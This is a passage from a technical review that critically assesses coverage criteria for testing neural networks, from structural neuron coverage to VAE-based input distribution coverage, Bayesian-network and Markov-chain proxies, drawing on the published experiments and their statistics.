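Dong and colleagues also examined whether adversarial examples that add more coverage make better training data. The gain in coverage did not correlate significantly with the gain in robustness after retraining for any criterion except top-k neuron coverage on CIFAR-10, where the correlation was negative. This experiment is closer to how developers would use coverage, but the sets of adversarial examples differed in size because the attacks' success rates ranged from 25% to 94%. The correlations also varied between families of networks, and GoogLeNet models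 often showed the opposite pattern to the others.

### Raising neuron coverage during an attack

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) built 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks that recognise digits, classify photographs or steer a car. They started with images divided equally among the classes and altered them with the Carlini/Wagner method or projected gradient descent. To both attacks they added a term that rewards spreading a layer's activations more evenly across its neurons, which usually raises neuron coverage. They produced the different suites by varying the weight of this term and other settings.

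They then correlated neuron coverage with three properties of the suites:

- the share of altered images on which the network failed,
- how natural the images looked, according to two standard scores from research on image generation,
- how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the classes.

For each property, they examined 64 combinations of network, attack, threshold and, for naturalness, score. They called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

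| Property | Strong positive relation | Negative relation |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising neuron coverage makes it harder to generate an effective test suite. Their data on failures better support a weaker conclusion, that coverage and failures are inconsistently related. With thresholds above 0, the average correlation for each attack and threshold was between −0.08 and 0.09. But on one network, ResNet56, five of the eight correlations were above 0.5.

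The design also makes negative correlations likely. The attack has to raise coverage as well as cause a failure, and raising coverage can make it harder to cause a failure. The attack's average success rate fell from 65% without the coverage term to 35% at that term's largest weight. An unrelated extra goal, such as making the image bluer, might have had a similar effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using neuron coverage as an objective for generating tests, the use Harel-Canada and colleagues warn about. It is weaker evidence about suites that testers build in other ways, and Harel-Canada and colleagues do not claim that neuron coverage is useless.

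### Failures and faults in natural images

Many of the experiments that support structural criteria rely on adversarial examples, which Sun and colleagues describe as a proxy for bugs. However, adversarial examples can raise coverage and failures together. Suppose a tester builds three suites of equal size in which 0%, 10% and 20% of the images are adversarial. If the adversarial images often produce extreme activations, boundary coverage and the number of failures will both rise from one suite to the next, but coverage could still be useless for comparing suites of ordinary images. The experiment in which Usman and colleagues swapped adversarial images into a test set of fixed size has this limitation.

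In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) therefore used natural images. They note that earlier studies had found a positive correlation between coverage and misclassified inputs when test suites contained adversarial examples, but no significant correlation when all inputs were natural.

They also object to counting failures. Imagine that suite P reveals 30 failures, all of them images of the digit 4 with a closed top that the network reads as a 9. Suite Q reveals only ten failures, but they have six different causes. P has three times as many failures, but a developer learns more from Q. In ordinary software, developers can often trace a failure to a faulty statement and count each such statement once. A network has no faulty statement to find, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimate the number of faults by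 grouping similar failures:

1. Collect the images that the network misclassifies, from both the training data and the test data.
2. Describe each image by 512 features from a separate network, VGG16, together with its correct class and the class that the tested network predicted.
3. Reduce these descriptions to fewer dimensions and group images that lie close together.
4. Discard images that belong to no group, and count each remaining group as one fault.

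One way to check whether a group of misclassified images shares a cause is to add 85% of them to the training data, retrain the network, and test it on the remaining 15%. When two networks were retrained this way, their accuracy on the remaining images improved significantly from zero. This supports the grouping, although training on most of any set of similar images would probably improve accuracy on the rest.

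Using five networks and four image collections, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no correlation between structural coverage and the number of faults that a suite revealed. In contrast, a measure called geometric diversity correlated positively with the number of faults. It also uses features from VGG16 and does not require running the tested network. If each row of a matrix V contains the features of one image, then

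geometric diversity = determinant of (V × V transposed).

This diversity score is the square of the volume that the images' feature vectors span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. Changing the second image's features to (0.9, 0.1) reduces it to 0.01, and two identical images score zero.

The comparison between diversity and structural coverage somewhat favors diversity. The diversity measure and the groups that count as faults both use features from VGG16, so a suite that is spread out in this feature space is likely to reach more groups. Structural criteria lack this advantage because they use the activations of the tested network. In preliminary experiments that counted misclassified images instead of groups, neither coverage nor diversity correlated significantly with the count. The evidence that diversity finds more faults therefore depends on how faults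 are counted, whereas structural coverage did poorly under both methods.

### Failing inputs compared with noisy ones

Ren and colleagues tested their seven selected criteria on transformer language models. They used four classification tasks, including sentiment analysis and sorting news articles, and two text-generation tasks. They mention five models in the introduction but give detailed results for LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, T5 with 220 million and BERT with 110 million.

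The classification experiments started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. Each text had two altered versions, both made by changing characters or words: one that the model still classified correctly and one that it got wrong. One enlarged suite combined the originals with the 5,000 altered texts that the model got right, and the other combined them with the 5,000 that it got wrong, so both contained 10,000 tests. A criterion that tracked failures should rank the second suite well above the first.

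Adding failing texts alone raised strong-activation coverage on LLaMA-2 from 45.1% to as much as 68.0%, but noisy texts that caused no failures raised it almost as much. The table gives examples of the average increase, in percentage points, for each type of model. Decoder-only models, such as LLaMA-2, generate text one token at a time, and encoder-only models, such as BERT, turn a whole text into internal values. T5 combines an encoder with a decoder.

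| Criterion | Type of model | Noisy texts added | Failing texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong-activation coverage | Decoder-only | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Boundary coverage | Encoder-decoder | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| 100-section coverage | Encoder-only | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | Decoder-only | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Causality-aware coverage | Decoder-only | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Ren and colleagues used neuron coverage with three thresholds and k-multisection coverage with three numbers of sections, so the seven criteria have 11 settings. With three types of model, this gives 33 comparisons. They report in the abstract that failing texts added only 0.32% more coverage than noisy ones, but give 0.28% in one passage. The rounded increases in their results table imply a difference of about 0.2 percentage points. By any of these figures, nearly all of the increase came from adding altered texts, whether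 or not the model failed on them.

Ren and colleagues repeated each comparison on five subsamples, and the failing texts produced significantly more coverage in 16 of the 26 comparisons they could test, so the small difference is not just random variation. The higher coverage could still come from larger alterations, because an attack keeps altering a text until the prediction changes, while the noise must leave the prediction unchanged.

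A tester also couldn't use such a small difference to choose between suites, because the score depended more on how the texts had changed than on whether the model failed. On LLaMA-2, strong-activation coverage was 68.0% for a suite with 5,000 failing texts from one attack and 62.0% for a suite with 5,000 from another, a difference of six percentage points. In the first row of the table, suites with 5,000 failures and with none differ by less than one point.

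### Replies to the negative results

Supporters of structural coverage can correctly object that some of these experiments used settings at which coverage was already saturated. BERT had 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 before Ren and colleagues added any altered text. Harel-Canada and colleagues found average coverage of 86% at a threshold of 0, which left little room for an increase. A higher threshold helps, as the neuron coverage row in the table shows. But saturation cannot explain the results for boundary and strong-activation coverage, which started at or below 50% and rose by similar amounts for failing and noisy texts.

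Another reply, from Kim and colleagues' review of NLC, is that failures are the wrong standard because a high failure rate doesn't imply high coverage. This is a good reason not to expect a perfect correlation. But anyone who accepts this reply can no longer claim that higher coverage means more failures, and needs another way to show that coverage is worth measuring.

Code coverage has been criticised in similar terms. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research on ordinary software in which coverage did not correlate with finding defects, yet engineers still use it. The comparison is limited because no test can expose a mistake in a line of code that never runs, whereas nobody knows whether a gap in a neuron's range hides a fault. The network may also have many failures in sections of the range that the tests have already covered. Dong and colleagues cite a finding that adversarial examples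 occur throughout the regions that coverage criteria define.

Many of the negative results also come from small image classifiers. Ren and colleagues extended the tests to a model with seven billion parameters and saw almost the same pattern for failing texts at every size. Their models date from 2018 to 2023, so the results may not apply to much larger models, but there are no positive results from larger models.

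Ren and colleagues list *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) among the studies critical of coverage criteria, but also cite it for acknowledging that the criteria have positive effects. Still, given the evidence above, testers have little reason to expect that if two test suites are the same size, the one with higher coverage will reveal more failures or faults.

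A network's activations can still be useful for estimating its accuracy. Li and colleagues start from the law of total variance:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between group averages.

Suppose a network is 95% accurate on one group of inputs and 65% accurate on another, and each group makes up half of the pool. If each prediction scores 1 when correct and 0 when wrong, the total variance is 0.16, of which 0.1375 lies within the groups and 0.0225 between them. Labelling 50 inputs from each group, instead of 100 at random from the whole pool, removes the between-group variance and lowers the standard error of the estimated accuracy from 4.0 to 3.7 percentage points.

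Li and colleagues apply this idea to the last hidden layer. They choose inputs whose activations there have a distribution similar to that of the whole pool, and they needed about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. Their method selects common activations in proportion to how often they occur, whereas coverage counts common and rare activations equally.

### Diversity and class balance

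The evidence that structural coverage reflects diversity is stronger. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with a suite of the same size made by slightly altering a few texts many times. They say they started with 100 texts, but their formula implies 500. A third suite contained more altered copies of the same texts. If coverage reflects diversity, the different texts should have the highest coverage, followed by the larger set of copies and then the smaller one.

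The scores followed this order in 26 of 33 cases on the classification tasks and 18 of 22 on the two generation tasks. That is 44 of 55 in total, though the paper's summary gives the number of cases as 56. Boundary, strong-activation and causality-aware coverage always produced the expected order. For example, strong-activation coverage of LLaMA-2 was 45.1% for the different texts, 36.4% for the larger set of copies and 26.5% for the smaller one. Neuron coverage followed the order whenever the threshold was 0.75. Coverage also rose as the number of starting texts gradually increased while the size of the test set stayed fixed.

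NLC and its order-dependent version were the least reliable, giving the expected order in only four of ten cases. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, only NLC ranked a set of images above noisy copies. Both experiments used the same basic design, so which criterion tracks diversity apparently depends on the network and on how the experimenters alter the inputs.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and diversity in sets of natural images. The two results can both be right. A criterion can distinguish thousands of different texts from thousands of copies of a few texts, but be too imprecise to distinguish two samples of natural images, which may differ only slightly in diversity.

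Ren and colleagues tested class balance with three suites: 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 2,500 texts from each of two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. The last two suites give a better test of balance because they are the same size, while the first is half as large. Of these two, the suite with two classes had higher coverage in 31 of 33 cases. In the other two cases, neuron coverage of BERT was already at or near 100%. The difference could be large. With a threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage of BERT was 67.5% for one class and 83.0% for two.

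This seems to conflict with the finding of Harel-Canada and colleagues that raising coverage rarely makes predictions more even across classes. But coverage may reflect balance in an ordinary test suite and stop doing so once a test generator maximises it. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so a generator can raise coverage by pushing every image towards those classes.

Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage to select a balanced set of texts for people to label. Their experiments make this plausible for test suites that differ greatly, as long as the coverage score isn't saturated. They don't show that coverage works better than simpler methods, such as removing near-duplicates and balancing the predicted classes.

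### Generating tests that fail

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a test generator for classification tasks. The generator started with 1,000 texts and altered them by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. It saved any altered text that made the model fail. If a text caused no failure but raised coverage, the generator queued it for further alteration. Each method produced 10,000 tests.

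| Method | Failures in 10,000 tests | Gain over random alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Random alteration | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 0.15 percentage points |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 2.26 percentage points |
| Strong-activation coverage | 1,801 | 2.12 percentage points |
| All three criteria | 2,045 | 4.56 percentage points |

The abstract gives the gain as 4.56%, which is the difference in percentage points between the last row and the first. The number of failures rose by 29%. The introduction gives a gain of 3.35%, which matches no row in the results.

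If the tests were independent, two runs of the same method would typically differ by about 50 failures. Neuron coverage alone therefore made no detectable difference, while the other gains are too large for such random variation to explain. On the generation tasks, Ren and colleagues measured BLEU, a score for how closely a text matches a reference. Random alterations lowered it by 7.11% and the combined criteria by 10.65%.

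Ren and colleagues argue that coverage is a weak signal that strengthens over many rounds, as the generator keeps alterations that produce new activations and drops the rest. Another explanation is that the generator's later tests may contain several changes, because it alters the texts in its queue again, while random alteration starts from the original texts. More changes could cause more failures even if coverage were irrelevant. Combining the criteria would strengthen this effect, because a text enters the queue if it raises any of the three scores. A fairer baseline would add randomly chosen texts to the queue at the same rate.

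Repeated alterations, such as several synonym substitutions and a change of tense, can also change what a text means, so a model that changes its answer may be right. The 2,045 failures could come from a few starting texts, so they don't show how many distinct faults the generator found.

Guidance from all three criteria also took time, about 265 seconds for classification and 7,702 seconds for generation. Ren and colleagues give no time for random alteration. At its measured failure rate, random alteration would need about 12,900 tests to find 2,045 failures. If generating another 2,900 random tests takes less time than calculating coverage, random alteration is the better choice for a tester who only wants more failures.

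Experiments on images have also produced mixed results. Guiding test generation by NLC produced far more failures than random changes did, but in DeepXplore the term that rewards neuron coverage reduced the number of disagreements between networks. Structural coverage can therefore be worth trying as a guide for a test generator, but the benefit depends on the criterion and how the generator uses it. Testers can measure the benefit on their own network by giving a guided and an unguided generator the same computing time and counting groups of similar failures instead of individual ones.

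## Coverage measured in a proxy model

Input coverage requires someone to name the factors that matter, which is hard for photographs and text. Structural coverage doesn't require this, but it involves thousands of neurons whose roles nobody knows. A tester can avoid both problems by using a proxy model, a second model that describes each input by a few numbers or states. The tester then takes the coverage items from those numbers or states.

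A proxy of the input distribution is trained on the same kind of data as the tested network but doesn't use the network, so a test suite gets the same score for every network that performs the task. A proxy of the tested network summarises that network's activations, so the tester has to rebuild the proxy whenever the network changes.

### How a variational autoencoder describes an input

The usual input proxy is a variational autoencoder, or VAE. It consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns an input into a short list of numbers, its latent coordinates, and the decoder turns those coordinates back into an input. For each coordinate, the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. During training, the VAE draws a random value from that distribution and passes it to the decoder. Training minimises

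reconstruction error + β × distance from a standard normal distribution.

The reconstruction error makes the coordinates carry information about the input. The distance term pulls every coordinate towards a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β sets the strength of that pull. For one coordinate, the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

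If the encoder sets μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 for an image, the divergence is about 2.3. A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has zero divergence and carries no information, and testers call it a noise coordinate.

*Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) illustrates this with dSprites, a collection of artificial images that each show one white shape on a black background. Each image has 4,096 pixels, but a VAE with six coordinates described them well. Changing five of the coordinates one at a time appeared to alter the shape's horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and type, while the sixth was noise. For photographs, coordinates rarely match recognisable features this neatly, and one coordinate may mix several.

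A proxy model describes an input more simply than the tested network does, but the proxy itself can have more parameters. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl) used variational autoencoders with 13 to 38 million parameters to test networks with fewer than one million.

### Manifold combination coverage

Byun and colleagues hypothesize that realistic images lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. A VAE's latent coordinates represent positions on this manifold.

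The tester divides each coordinate into intervals that contain equal numbers of training inputs. Choosing one interval for every coordinate defines a cell, and the score is

manifold combination coverage = (cells that contain at least one test) ÷ (all cells).

In an illustration by Byun and colleagues, two coordinates with ten intervals each give 100 cells. A test suite of 45 handwritten digits, which deliberately contains no 2s or 6s, covers 34 of them. When they passed points from uncovered cells through the decoder, some of the images showed the missing digits. A tester can therefore view images from a gap in coverage even though nobody has named what the coordinates represent.

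Byun and colleagues used seven coordinates in their experiments. Dividing each coordinate into five intervals gives 78,125 cells, of which a suite of 10,000 tests could cover at most 12.8%. Using six intervals gives 279,936 cells and lowers that maximum to 3.6%.

Dola and colleagues criticise an earlier version of this criterion for counting full combinations, which would give on the order of 10⁸¹ cells for several of their VAEs. They also object that it kept noise coordinates, included cells that no realistic input can reach, and counted unrealistic inputs towards coverage.

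### Input Distribution Coverage step by step

Input Distribution Coverage, or IDC, addresses these objections by filtering the tests and counting combinations of only a few coordinates at a time. The calculation has five steps:

1. Remove out-of-distribution tests, which are inputs that a detector judges too unlike the training data.
2. Encode each remaining test and use the means as its latent coordinates.
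3. Drop the noise coordinates. Dola and colleagues dropped those with an average divergence below 0.01.
4. Divide each remaining coordinate into intervals that are equally likely under a standard normal distribution.
5. Count the t-way combinations of intervals that appear in at least one test, and divide by the number of feasible combinations.

Between the third and fourth steps, IDC also removes tests whose coordinates lie too close to or too far from the centre of the latent space. Most points drawn from a normal distribution with many coordinates lie in a shell around the centre, and the tester chooses how much of the probability the shell contains. Dola and colleagues chose 99.99%.

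Suppose a VAE has eight useful coordinates and the tester divides each one into five intervals, at −0.84, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.84. There are 56 ways to choose three coordinates and 5³ = 125 combinations of intervals for each choice. With t = 3, the number of items is therefore

56 × 125 = 7,000.

One test covers 56 of them, so full coverage requires at least 125 tests. In practice it takes more, because a perfect arrangement of 125 tests exists for at most six coordinates with five intervals. If the tests were random and the coordinates independent, 125 tests would cover about 63% of the items on average. About 1,100 tests would be necessary before the expected number of missing items fell below one. Covering every combination of all eight coordinates would require 390,625 tests. (IDC's formal definition requires an even number of intervals, so that none of them includes values on both sides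 of zero, but the arithmetic is the same.)

If three of the eight coordinates in this example were noise, every test's values for those three would be near zero and fall into the middle interval. Only 2,076 of the 7,000 items would then be reachable, so even a suite that covered all of them would score about 30%.

Dola and colleagues work through a smaller case with four dSprites tests. The detector removes one of them, an entirely black image. The VAE has ten coordinates, five of which are noise, and the tester divides each of the other five into four intervals. With t = 1 there are 20 items, and the three remaining tests cover 11 of them, or 55%.

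### Comparisons with structural criteria

Byun and colleagues compared criteria by using each one to choose tests from large pools that combined ordinary images with corrupted or separately collected ones. They went through each pool in random order and kept an image only if it raised coverage, until the suite reached its maximum size. Limiting the size makes the comparison fairer.

The table gives the range across three networks for two tasks: recognising MNIST digits and predicting steering angles from Udacity driving images. The last row shows a method that selects the images on which the network is least certain, which is not a coverage criterion.

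| Way of choosing tests | Failing tests, MNIST | Failing tests, Udacity |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.0% to 11.5% | 16.0% to 17.4% |
| Manifold combination coverage, six intervals | 7.1% to 7.7% | 40.0% to 65.0% |
| 20-section coverage | 3.8% to 10.7% | 16.6% to 25.1% |
| Boundary coverage | 1.4% to 6.3% | 15.5% to 35.4% |
| Surprise coverage, distance-ratio version | 20.7% to 26.6% | – |
| Network's uncertainty | 31.0% to 41.0% | 55.7% to 78.3% |

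The percentages appear to be shares of the maximum suite size, so some of the low figures for structural criteria probably come from suites that stopped growing early because no remaining image raised their coverage. Early stopping doesn't seem to explain why manifold coverage did worse than random selection on MNIST, because five and six intervals gave almost identical results.

On CIFAR-10, manifold coverage found about as many failures as random selection, roughly 11%. That figure is hard to interpret because one of the networks had a reported test accuracy of 69%, which implies many more failures.

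Manifold coverage helped most on the driving images, which came from different circumstances than the training data. Requiring tests from many cells may favour unfamiliar scenes, where the networks often fail. If so, the benefit depends on how much the pool differs from the training data. Choosing images by the network's uncertainty revealed more failures on all three tasks, and combining uncertainty with any coverage criterion revealed fewer failures than using uncertainty alone. But uncertainty only ranks inputs and doesn't measure how thorough a suite is.

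Manifold coverage did better at keeping the suite balanced. Byun and colleagues scored how closely the distribution of labels in a suite matched that of the training data, with 1 as a perfect match. On the driving images, manifold coverage with five intervals scored about 0.80 and random selection about 0.64. On MNIST, random selection already scored about 0.98, which left little room for improvement. When they added 1,000 selected tests to the training data and retrained the networks, no criterion consistently gave the largest improvement, and manifold coverage did worse than the structural criteria on average.

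Dola and colleagues tested whether IDC responds to new features or just to more images. Using dSprites, they began with images that showed only some values of one feature, such as two of the six sizes. They then added either images with a new value or many more images with the original values. Coverage was 60.6% for the two smallest sizes. Adding about 12,300 images of a third size raised it to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 more images of the original two sizes raised it only to 63.2%. Images with a new value had the larger effect in 585 of 750 comparisons.

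Rotation was an exception because a square looks the same after a quarter turn, and an ellipse after a half turn. Many images labelled as new rotations therefore looked the same as others, and the VAE, which learned only from the images, could not distinguish them.

Another experiment compared IDC with six structural criteria on suites that grew by 1,000 generated images at a time. Coverage rose by less than 1% in five of 25 cases for IDC, eight for distance-ratio surprise coverage and 19 for strong-activation coverage. Dola and colleagues see larger increases as evidence of greater sensitivity to new tests, but a score can also rise because the suite is larger. They used 20 intervals with t = 3, so each test covers one in 8,000 items. If coordinates were independent and normally distributed, 10,000 tests would score about 71%, and another 1,000 ordinary tests would raise that to 75%. An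 increase above 1% therefore doesn't show that the generated images were unusual.

### Generating tests for missing combinations

Testers can use a decoder to view gaps in coverage and to create inputs that fill them. In the dSprites example, the four tests left nine of the 20 intervals uncovered. Dola and colleagues chose two points in the latent space that together covered all nine, added random values for the noise coordinates and passed the points through the decoder. The two resulting images raised 1-way coverage from 55% to 100%.

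CIT4DNN automates a related process, but it builds a complete suite instead of filling gaps in an existing one. Dola (2023), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, describes three stages:

1. A solver builds a covering array, a table in which every t-way combination of intervals occurs in at least one row. Each row names one interval for every coordinate and must include at least one point in the part of the latent space that the tester has chosen.
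2. The tool picks a point that matches each row and lies in the chosen part of the latent space.
3. The decoder turns each point into a test input.

A tester can direct CIT4DNN towards rare inputs by choosing an outer shell of the latent space, such as the region between the boundaries that contain 97% and 99% of the probability. The tool moves any point outside that region into it. Rearranging the columns of the covering array produces more tests without running the solver again. The same array also works for other data sets if the generative model has the same number of coordinates. CIT4DNN doesn't need an encoder, so it can use generative models that have only a decoder.

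*Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks Using Latent Space Combinatorial Testing* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) reports that CIT4DNN generates more diverse tests than earlier tools and is better at targeting rare inputs that reveal failures.

CIT4DNN guarantees that its latent points achieve full t-way coverage of the chosen region, but this guarantee doesn't extend to the images decoded from them. A decoder may produce nearly the same image from two different points, or an unrecognisable one. If an encoder is available, the tester can encode the images and check that they still fall into the intended intervals. The images also have no labels, so the tester still needs an oracle.

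### A Bayesian network of hidden features

A proxy of the tested network summarises the network's activations rather than its inputs. DeepConcolic, a tool that generates tests for image classifiers and similar networks, can use a Bayesian network as the proxy. A Bayesian network is a set of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

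The tool builds the proxy model by running training data through the tested network and reducing the activations of each chosen layer to a few coordinates, called hidden features. It divides each feature into intervals and draws arrows from the features in one layer to those in the next. It then fills in the probability tables using the inputs to be assessed.

The Bayesian network has two kinds of coverage items. The first is an interval of a single feature, which is covered if its probability in the test suite reaches a small threshold. The second is an interval of a feature paired with a combination of intervals in the preceding layer, which is covered if the conditional probability of the interval given that combination reaches the threshold. For example, suppose two features in one layer point to one feature in the next, and each of the three features has three intervals. There are then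 nine items of the first kind and 3 × 9 = 27 of the second. One input can contribute to three items of the first kind but only one of the second.

This keeps some of the information that path coverage aims for, with far fewer items. A suite can reach every interval of every feature without ever putting two early features in a particular state while the later feature is high. But the number of items still grows quickly. A feature with five intervals that depends on five others, each with five intervals, has 5⁶ = 15,625 dependence items.

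A feature-weighted version gives more weight to features whose distribution changes most when the inputs change slightly. Suppose a suite covers 40% of the intervals of a feature with weight 0.9 and all the intervals of a feature with weight 0.1. The unweighted average is 70%, and the weighted score is 46%. The weights help testers concentrate on sensitive parts of the network, but they assume that failures are more likely there. A feature that hardly responds to small input changes could still cause failures on unusual scenes.

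*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* explains that DeepConcolic chooses an uncovered item and searches for a small change to an existing input that would cover it. It rejects the new input if the change exceeds a limit, such as a maximum change to any pixel. If the change is within the limit and the network labels the new input differently from the original, the tool reports an adversarial example. The coverage items may describe high-level features, but the generated tests still look much like existing ones. CIT4DNN, by contrast, can produce images that resemble no particular existing test.

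### A Markov chain for recurrent networks

A recurrent network passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step of a sequence to the next. DeepStellar reduces these hidden states to a few coordinates and divides the resulting space into a grid. Each cell is an abstract state, and a move from one cell to another between steps is a transition. DeepStellar estimates the probability of each transition from the training data. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

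The main coverage items are the abstract states and transitions that occurred in the training data. DeepStellar also has a criterion for states outside the range seen in training, which resembles boundary coverage for single neurons.

Suppose the training data visited cells 1 to 4 and produced the transitions 1→2, 2→3, 3→2, 3→4 and 4→1. A test that moves through cells 1, 2, 3 and 2 covers three of the four states, or 75%, and three of the five transitions, or 60%. If the test then moves from cell 2 to cell 4, state coverage rises to 100%, but transition coverage stays at 60% because 2→4 never occurred in training.

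A 12-word text processed one word per step produces at most 12 states and 11 transitions, so longer texts can cover more of both. Testers who compare suites should therefore keep the total number of steps equal, not just the number of texts.

The Markov chain also discards history. Two hidden states can fall into the same cell even though the network has read different words and will behave differently later. A tester can check how much this matters by predicting the next cell from the current cell alone, and then from the current and previous cells together. If the second prediction is much more accurate on new data, a transition omits information that affects the network's behaviour. The tester can make the grid finer or count sequences of three states, but either change adds items to cover.

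### What the proxy may leave out

A VAE can omit small details that matter greatly to the tested network. Its reconstruction error usually adds up differences over all pixels. A distant pedestrian of 10 × 20 pixels takes up 0.02% of a one-million-pixel image, so omitting the pedestrian may barely change the total. If the VAE does omit such pedestrians, the coverage score would be the same with or without them.

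Dola and colleagues reduced ImageNet photographs from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 pixels before training a VAE, while the tested networks used the larger images. The VAE received about 2% as many pixels, so two photographs that differed only in small details could become almost identical before they reached the encoder.

To check for such losses, a tester can encode and decode new inputs, then run the tested network on both the originals and the reconstructions. If the predictions often differ, the proxy may have lost something the network uses, though blur in the reconstructions can also change the predictions. The tester can also change one important detail in an input, such as a traffic light's colour, and see whether the latent coordinates change. If the proxy is a Bayesian network of hidden features, the tester can similarly check how well those features predict the tested network's output.

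IDC also requires the latent coordinates to follow a standard normal distribution. Dola and colleagues show one VAE for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, that violates this. Almost all images lie near the middle of its second coordinate, so nine of that coordinate's 20 intervals are effectively unreachable. The VAE has 15 useful coordinates, so a fifth of all 3-way items involve the second one. The score can therefore reach at most about 91%, even if every other item is feasible.

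IDC's feasibility calculation doesn't detect this, because it assumes the normal distribution. With 20 intervals and t = 3, it removes no items, because the outermost intervals begin at 1.64 and three of them meet 2.85 from the centre, well inside the shell. Plotting where the training data falls along each coordinate reveals such gaps.

### Whether the coordinates matter for failures

Dola and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between IDC and the number of failures. They built a series of 20 suites. The first contained the images in one interval of a coordinate, and each later suite contained all the tests in the previous one plus the images from the next interval.

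In such a series, neither coverage nor the number of failures can fall. If both rise at every step, their rank correlation is 1, even if the coordinate is unrelated to failures. The number of images would correlate with failures just as well. The experiment suggests that failures occur throughout the latent space, but not that suites with higher coverage find more failures than other suites of the same size.

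Comparing IDC with the detection of deliberate faults raises further doubts. Dola and colleagues split the MNIST test digits into two suites, one with digits tilted left and the other with digits tilted right. For each suite, they measured IDC and the share of faulty networks, created with DeepCrime, that the suite detected.

| Test suite | IDC | Faulty networks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Digits tilted left | 36.3% | 100% |
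| Digits tilted right | 32.8% | 93.3% |
| All digits | 59.3% | 100% |

They conclude that IDC is more sensitive to missing features than fault detection is, and note that the tool doesn't create faults related to such features. This is plausible, but the left-tilted digits found every fault that the full suite found, despite their lower coverage. Some of the drop in coverage also comes from the smaller suite size. If each half contained about 5,000 digits and coordinates were independent, size alone would reduce the score by about a third, compared with the measured reductions of 39% and 45%.

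Testers can examine their own coordinates more directly by labeling a random sample of inputs, calculating the failure rate in each interval, and checking on a second sample whether the differences persist. If the network fails on about 5% of inputs in every interval of a coordinate, covering all its intervals won't help to find failures. If the rate is 2% in one interval and 30% in another, the coordinate is useful.

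### Rare inputs and the filter

An out-of-distribution filter prevents random noise from raising the score, but it may also discard rare inputs that the system will encounter in use. Dola and colleagues mainly use the likelihood regret detector, which measures how likely an input is according to a VAE, trains the encoder further on that input alone, and measures how much the likelihood improves. A large improvement suggests that the original VAE modeled the input poorly.

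The tester sets the detector's threshold using examples of unwanted inputs. For MNIST, these included clothing, colour photographs, random noise and images of a single shade. A threshold that separates digits from clothing may still reject an unusual but readable digit. Cameras often take pictures in poor light, but the filter removed the vast majority of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images with altered brightness, so Dola and colleagues left those images out of the results.

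Detectors also differ in how many images they accept and how fast they run. Of the same 2,000 generated CIFAR-10 images, likelihood regret accepted 1,686, a method based on image complexity accepted 1,845, and ODIN, which uses a classifier, accepted 1,628. Likelihood regret took about 1.2 seconds per image and ODIN about 0.09. For 10,000 images, filtering took more than 99% of the total computing time, which is a strong reason to choose a faster detector.

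In the Udacity experiment, manifold coverage had no filter and found the most failures in scenes unlike the training data. A strict filter might have removed some of those scenes, and the failures they revealed, before they could count.

Testers can collect valid rare inputs, such as photographs taken in heavy snow, and measure how many the filter rejects. They can also have people inspect a sample of rejected tests and run the network on the valid ones. If the network often fails on these valid tests, the filtered score omits a dangerous part of the input space. Reporting the number of rejected tests beside the score would make the omission visible.

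The shell causes a similar problem. Setting its probability to 99.99% excludes about one ordinary input in 10,000, even if the VAE is perfect. A system that processes ten million images would receive about 1,000 such inputs. Dola and colleagues propose measuring coverage separately in thin outer shells to assess tests of rare events. This could help with rare combinations of familiar features, but it can't reveal a kind of object absent from the VAE's training data.

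### What changes when the proxy is retrained

Retraining a VAE can change what every coverage item means. For example, coordinate 3 may represent slant after one training run and line thickness after another. A list of missing combinations saved from the old VAE is then useless with the new one, even if their coverage scores are similar.

The score can also change if the new coordinates mix the same features differently. Suppose two coordinates have two intervals each, divided at zero, and a suite contains the points (1, 0.2), (1, −0.2), (−1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2). They cover all four combinations. Rotating the points by 45 degrees gives approximately

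(0.57, 0.85), (0.85, 0.57), (−0.85, −0.57), (−0.57, −0.85).

These cover only two combinations, so the score falls from 100% to 50%. The distances between the tests are the same, and a normal distribution looks the same after rotation.

Dola and colleagues trained each of their dSprites VAEs ten times and found that new features still tended to raise coverage more than extra images did. This supports using a single VAE to compare test suites, but it doesn't show that a particular coverage percentage or list of gaps would stay the same after retraining. They trained the VAEs for the other data sets only once.

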